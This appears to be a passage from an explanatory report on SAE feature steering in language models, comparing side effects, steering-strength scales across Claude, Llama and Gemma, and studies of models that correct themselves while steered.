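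Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, combining eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and truthfulness. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No steering method brought in more of the concept than a good prompt did without also doing more damage. Methods trained for steering had a better balance between the intended effect and side effects than methods that weren't, which include SAE features. The comparison across languages, run on Gemma 2 2B, included only methods that raised the AxBench score by at least 0.1, which excluded both SAE methods. For 11 of the 13 methods included, answers drifted further from the instruction when the prompt was in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish than when it was in English, so a test in one language can understate the harm.

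Automatic checks can also understate the side effects of steering. Researchers often screen steered text for endless loops and answers that are too short. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a check of this kind on 96 answers from Qwen with the disclaimer feature turned up to a coefficient of 500, and it flagged none. Only 12 of those answers passed a stricter check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

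### Which of these findings have been tested on Claude?

Anthropic has tested a few of these points on closed models. Durmus and colleagues steered features in Claude 3 Sonnet and found effects they would not have expected from the texts that activate those features. They also found that high steering strengths lowered MMLU accuracy. Anthropic's control with random features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 helps test whether the choice of direction matters, but not whether steering reduces the model's abilities.

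The rest of the evidence comes only from open models, and only Anthropic could repeat these tests on Claude. Chalnev and colleagues tested SAE-TS only on Gemma 2, and Hoang and colleagues tested consistency across contexts only on Gemma 2 2B. The largest model in Duan's study was Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence on crowded directions and on steering three features at once is also limited to small open models.

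## Why did Claude stay coherent at strengths that break a small Llama?

Templeton and colleagues got many of their published results by clamping a feature to 5 or 10 times its maximum activation. For the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the same multiples would be strengths of about 24 to 48. But that model nearly always produced gibberish above 20 and did best at 8.5, which is 1.8 times the feature's maximum.

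The size of the gap depends on what counts as breaking. In Anthropic's tests, Claude's exam scores fell sharply beyond a factor of 5, so steering at 10 probably hurt its performance too. But in the nurse example, Claude still wrote readable sentences at a factor of 12, while Llama was writing "E E E E E" at a little over twice the maximum. If both factors are multiples of the maximum, Claude remained readable at more than five times the strength that broke Llama.

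Nobody has fully explained this, and outsiders can't without figures that Anthropic has kept private. Part of the difference probably comes from how steering strength is measured, because ten times a feature's maximum activation may have been a smaller push in Claude than it would be in Llama. Claude's size may explain some of the rest, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### The experiments on one scale

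Llama's layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before they read it, so a large push in one direction weakens everything else in the stream, including the information about the user's question and the grammar of the answer. A typical activation at the Eiffel Tower feature's layer has a norm of about 15. Adding a push of size 8.5 at right angles to that activation leaves the original signal at 87% of its usual strength. A push of 24 leaves it at 53%, and a push of 48 leaves it at 30%.

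The push divided by the activation's norm is therefore a better common scale than the multiple of the maximum. The last column of the table lists this ratio where it can be calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment | Features in the SAE | Layer | Operation | Scale | Strengths that worked | Push divided by norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, bridge | 34 million | Middle (number not published) | Clamping | Multiple of maximum | 10 in the published example | Not published |
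| Claude 3 Sonnet, 29 features | 34 million | Middle (number not published) | Probably addition | Probably multiple of maximum | −5 to 5 | Not published |
| Gemma 2 9B, Stack Exchange labels | About 131,000 | 17 and 32 | Clamping | Raw | Chosen for each feature from 100 to 575 | Requires the norms at both layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Eiffel Tower | At least 21,577, judging by the feature's number | 15 | Addition | Raw | Best at 8.5 | 0.57 |
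| Llama 3.1 8B, coffee and other subjects | 32,768 | Mostly 15 to 18 | Probably addition | Coefficient on directions of unequal length | About 1 to 15, depending on the feature | Requires each direction's length |
| Llama 3.3 70B, pirate speech | No figure in Goodfire's write-up | 50 | Probably addition | Goodfire's own | About 0.5 | Requires Goodfire's conversion rule |

The strengths for Gemma are much larger than Llama's 8.5, but most of the difference could come from the size of the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen tried strengths from 100 to 575 in steps of 25, so 100 and 575 are the ends of their search, not the limits of a usable range. If the activation norms in Gemma 2 9B were similar to the 772 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in Gemma 2 2B, the search would run from 0.13 to 0.74 on the common scale, a range that includes Llama's 0.57. The 9B model's actual norms could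 be quite different.

Raw strengths vary just as much when researchers steer without an SAE. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) lists the strength ranges that an earlier method used for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: 3 to 4 for Mistral, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1, 13 to 16 for Qwen 2.5 and 20 to 23 for Falcon. The models are nearly the same size, so size can't explain the sixfold spread.

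Some researchers avoid the problem by setting the steering strength relative to the norm. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses about 15% of the norm, which was a raw strength of 26 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 20 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Anthropic also measured strength relative to the norm when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. But there is no agreed rule for choosing a strength, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical study, describes current practice as ad hoc tuning.

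### Could the bridge feature have had a small maximum?

The Eiffel Tower feature's maximum is 4.77/15, or about 0.32 of the activation's norm. Suppose that Claude, like Llama, does best with a push of 0.57 of the norm. Steering the bridge feature at ten times its maximum would give that push if the maximum were about 0.057 of the norm, less than a fifth of the Eiffel Tower feature's. Steering a feature at five times its maximum, the end of Claude's measured range, would give the same push if the maximum were about 0.11 of the norm.

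A rough calculation suggests which of these is realistic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token in Claude's SAEs, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance. If 300 features at right angles to one another shared that 65% equally, and the variance were about the same as the average squared norm, each would contribute

√(0.65 / 300) ≈ 0.047

of the norm. Real features contribute unequally and their directions overlap, so this is only an order of magnitude. Still, a feature at the highest value it ever reached should be well above the average contribution. A maximum of 0.11 is believable on this estimate, while 0.057 looks too low. A small maximum could therefore explain why Claude coped with a factor of 5, but probably not all of the bridge example at 10.

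The same calculation shows why the unit changes from one SAE to another. When fewer features are active at once, each must account for more of the activation. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has an average of 91 active features, which gives 0.085 if it also accounts for 65% of the variance. The sparse SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 10, which gives 0.25. Ten times the maximum is probably a much larger push in an SAE like theirs than in Claude's.

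The large number of features in Claude's SAE may also help explain its robustness. A larger SAE tends to split a subject into several features, as Claude's did with San Francisco, and each may then carry only part of the signal. Goodfire's preference for narrower, sparser SAEs doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how well features steer. A sparse SAE could steer better even if the model tolerates only lower multiples of its features' maximum activations.

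Anyone with a suitable graphics card could test this on Gemma, because Gemma Scope includes SAEs of different widths and sparsities for the same layers. They would find a feature for the same landmark in each of a layer's SAEs and steer with it until the text breaks down. If the breaking point varies across SAEs when measured as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, but stays constant as a share of the layer's activation norm, the variation comes from the choice of unit.

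### The recorded maximum and the rescaling

Searching more text can raise a recorded maximum but never lower it. If Claude's maxima came from more text than the 4.77 figure did, Claude's unit would be larger by comparison, and the model's robustness would be even harder to explain.

An error in the other direction is a more promising explanation. Anthropic trained its SAEs with a penalty that makes them underestimate the values of active features. The true maximum strength of the bridge direction in text about the bridge was therefore higher than the recorded maximum, so ten times the recorded figure was less than ten times the true one. Anthropic could check the size of this error by keeping the SAE's directions fixed and recalculating the values that best rebuild the activations. Outsiders can't even read the unit off Anthropic's published examples with confidence, because those texts come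 from two public datasets, The Pile and Common Crawl, and not from the company's internal training data.

The marker that opens every text inflates the maximum activations of some Llama features, but the Eiffel Tower feature isn't one of them, so this doesn't explain why Llama broke down at such a low multiple.

Anthropic also rescaled Claude's activations before training the SAEs, but this doesn't explain Claude's coherence. Multiplying every activation by a constant multiplies the norm and the feature's maximum equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. Rescaling matters only for estimating the raw size of Claude's activations. Goodfire notes that special tokens, such as the opening marker, often have very large activations. If Anthropic's average included them, ordinary tokens had activations shorter than the √D estimate.

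### Sampling settings and selected examples

The Llama sweep used a temperature of 1 and no repetition penalty, while Anthropic hasn't published the settings of its demo. A lower temperature and a penalty helped Llama at a strength of 8.5, but they are unlikely to make a strength of 24 usable. Ronge and colleagues used both in their tests on coffee, and the grammar of the output from one feature had still deteriorated by the time the coefficient reached 8. Repeating the Eiffel Tower sweep at several temperatures, with and without the penalty, would show how far the breaking point moves.

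Anthropic's selection of answers could also make steering at 10 look more reliable than it was. That selection can't explain the measured range of −5 to 5, which held for all 29 features. However, the range was measured with a multiple-choice exam, which was a lenient test.

A researcher could easily test how much selection would help Llama by generating several hundred answers at a strength of 24 and publishing only the best ten. Even those ten would probably not look like Golden Gate Claude's answers, since nearly everything above 20 was gibberish. Only Anthropic can run the reverse test, which is to grade every answer Claude gives to 400 prompts at a factor of 10.

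### Are larger models more robust?

Claude 3 Sonnet is probably much larger than Llama 3.1 8B. The best evidence that size helps preserve coherence is a test of Goodfire's Auto Steer by Sprejer and colleagues. Steering raised the behaviour grade by similar amounts on both models tested, but coherence fell by 2.4 points on the 8B model and only 1.0 on the 70B model. The comparison is imperfect because Auto Steer chose different features for each model, and nobody outside Goodfire knows how strongly it steered either one.

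There is also evidence from steering without SAEs. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) cites Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that contrast vectors have less effect on larger Llama 2 models. If that also applies to features, a larger model would need stronger steering to show any effect, and might tolerate stronger steering before breaking down.

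One possible reason is that a larger model usually has more layers after the point of steering, and these may partly repair the activation. Researchers could test directly whether size matters by using Goodfire's public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They could steer the same landmark in both models, measure each push as a share of the activation's norm, and have one judge grade the answers. If both models lose coherence at about the same share, size is not the explanation.

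### Models that correct themselves

McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at the research company AE Studio, studied a more visible kind of robustness. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes starts an answer off topic, writes that it has made a mistake, and returns to the question while the steering is still on. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

Researchers gave five models 38 requests for explanations, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping, and steered each answer with a feature unrelated to the request. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while turning up a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Its second attempt still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

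A fixed strength would have been too weak for some features and too strong for others, so the researchers tuned the strength for each feature until first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each attempt, counting a new attempt only where the model explicitly started again. The headline figure is the share of all answers in which the model started again and the last attempt scored higher than the first.

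| Model | Steered answers | Answers with a restart | Answers with a successful restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,512 | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,914 | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4,668 | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,948 | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |

Without steering, none of the models restarted in any of 7,892 answers. Four other judge models also ranked Llama 3.3 70B clearly first.

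Only one model stands out for correcting itself, which isn't enough to show that large models do so and small ones don't. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate that model's size from its architecture and training. They also steered it at layer 33 of 80, about 41% of the way through, but steered the 8B model at layer 19 of 32, about 59%. They chose layer 33 partly because self-correction was easier to interpret there, and they suspect that steering earlier leaves the model more computation in which to recover. Steering the 8B model at layer 13, about the same relative depth, would make the comparison fairer.

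Goodfire trained the SAE on layer 50, but the researchers steered at layer 33, where a direction from layer 50 might mean something different and be easier for the model to overcome. They also steered at layer 33 with vectors made from the model's activations at that layer on titles of Wikipedia articles. The model corrected itself successfully in 3.6% of 278 answers, almost the same rate as with the SAE directions, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the self-correction.

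Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model start again, even if it doesn't detect the steering. When researchers gave an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B the off-topic opening of a steered answer and let it continue, it restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. With steering on, the model restarted only 2 to 3% of the time on the same requests, and about half of those restarts succeeded, so steering makes the correction harder. These results fit the milder explanation of why Claude condemned its own racist abuse.

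Staying on topic after a correction is harder to explain. The researchers compared three ways of continuing under steering, using 447 answers in which the model had corrected itself. With no earlier text to continue from, the continuation scored 8.7. After an on-topic passage of matching length from the unsteered model, it scored 30.4, while the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the wording of the correction gives the model a better context than ordinary on-topic text, or because the correction activates other internal mechanisms.

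Some of the model's features seem to contribute to self-correction. Setting 26 features associated with it to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while doing the same to random, similarly active features did not lower it. About half of the 26 are more active on text that stays on topic, so the group isn't simply a detector of distraction.

Self-correction is too rare to explain why Claude stayed coherent. Even Llama 3.3 70B explicitly and successfully corrected itself in only about 4% of answers, although the judge would have missed any recovery that the model didn't announce. These corrections also happened mostly near the strength at which the model went off topic. At higher strengths the text broke down into repetition, so the model had little chance to recover.

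Recovery during an answer complicates comparisons between small and large models. A judge that gives one grade to a whole answer may count a recovery as weak steering or as good coherence, depending on its instructions, which would affect the 70B model more than the others. Recovery also depends on the prompt. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to get back on track after going off topic, successful restarts in Llama 3.3 70B rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. A fair comparison would need to give every model the same system prompt and report restarts separately from the overall score.
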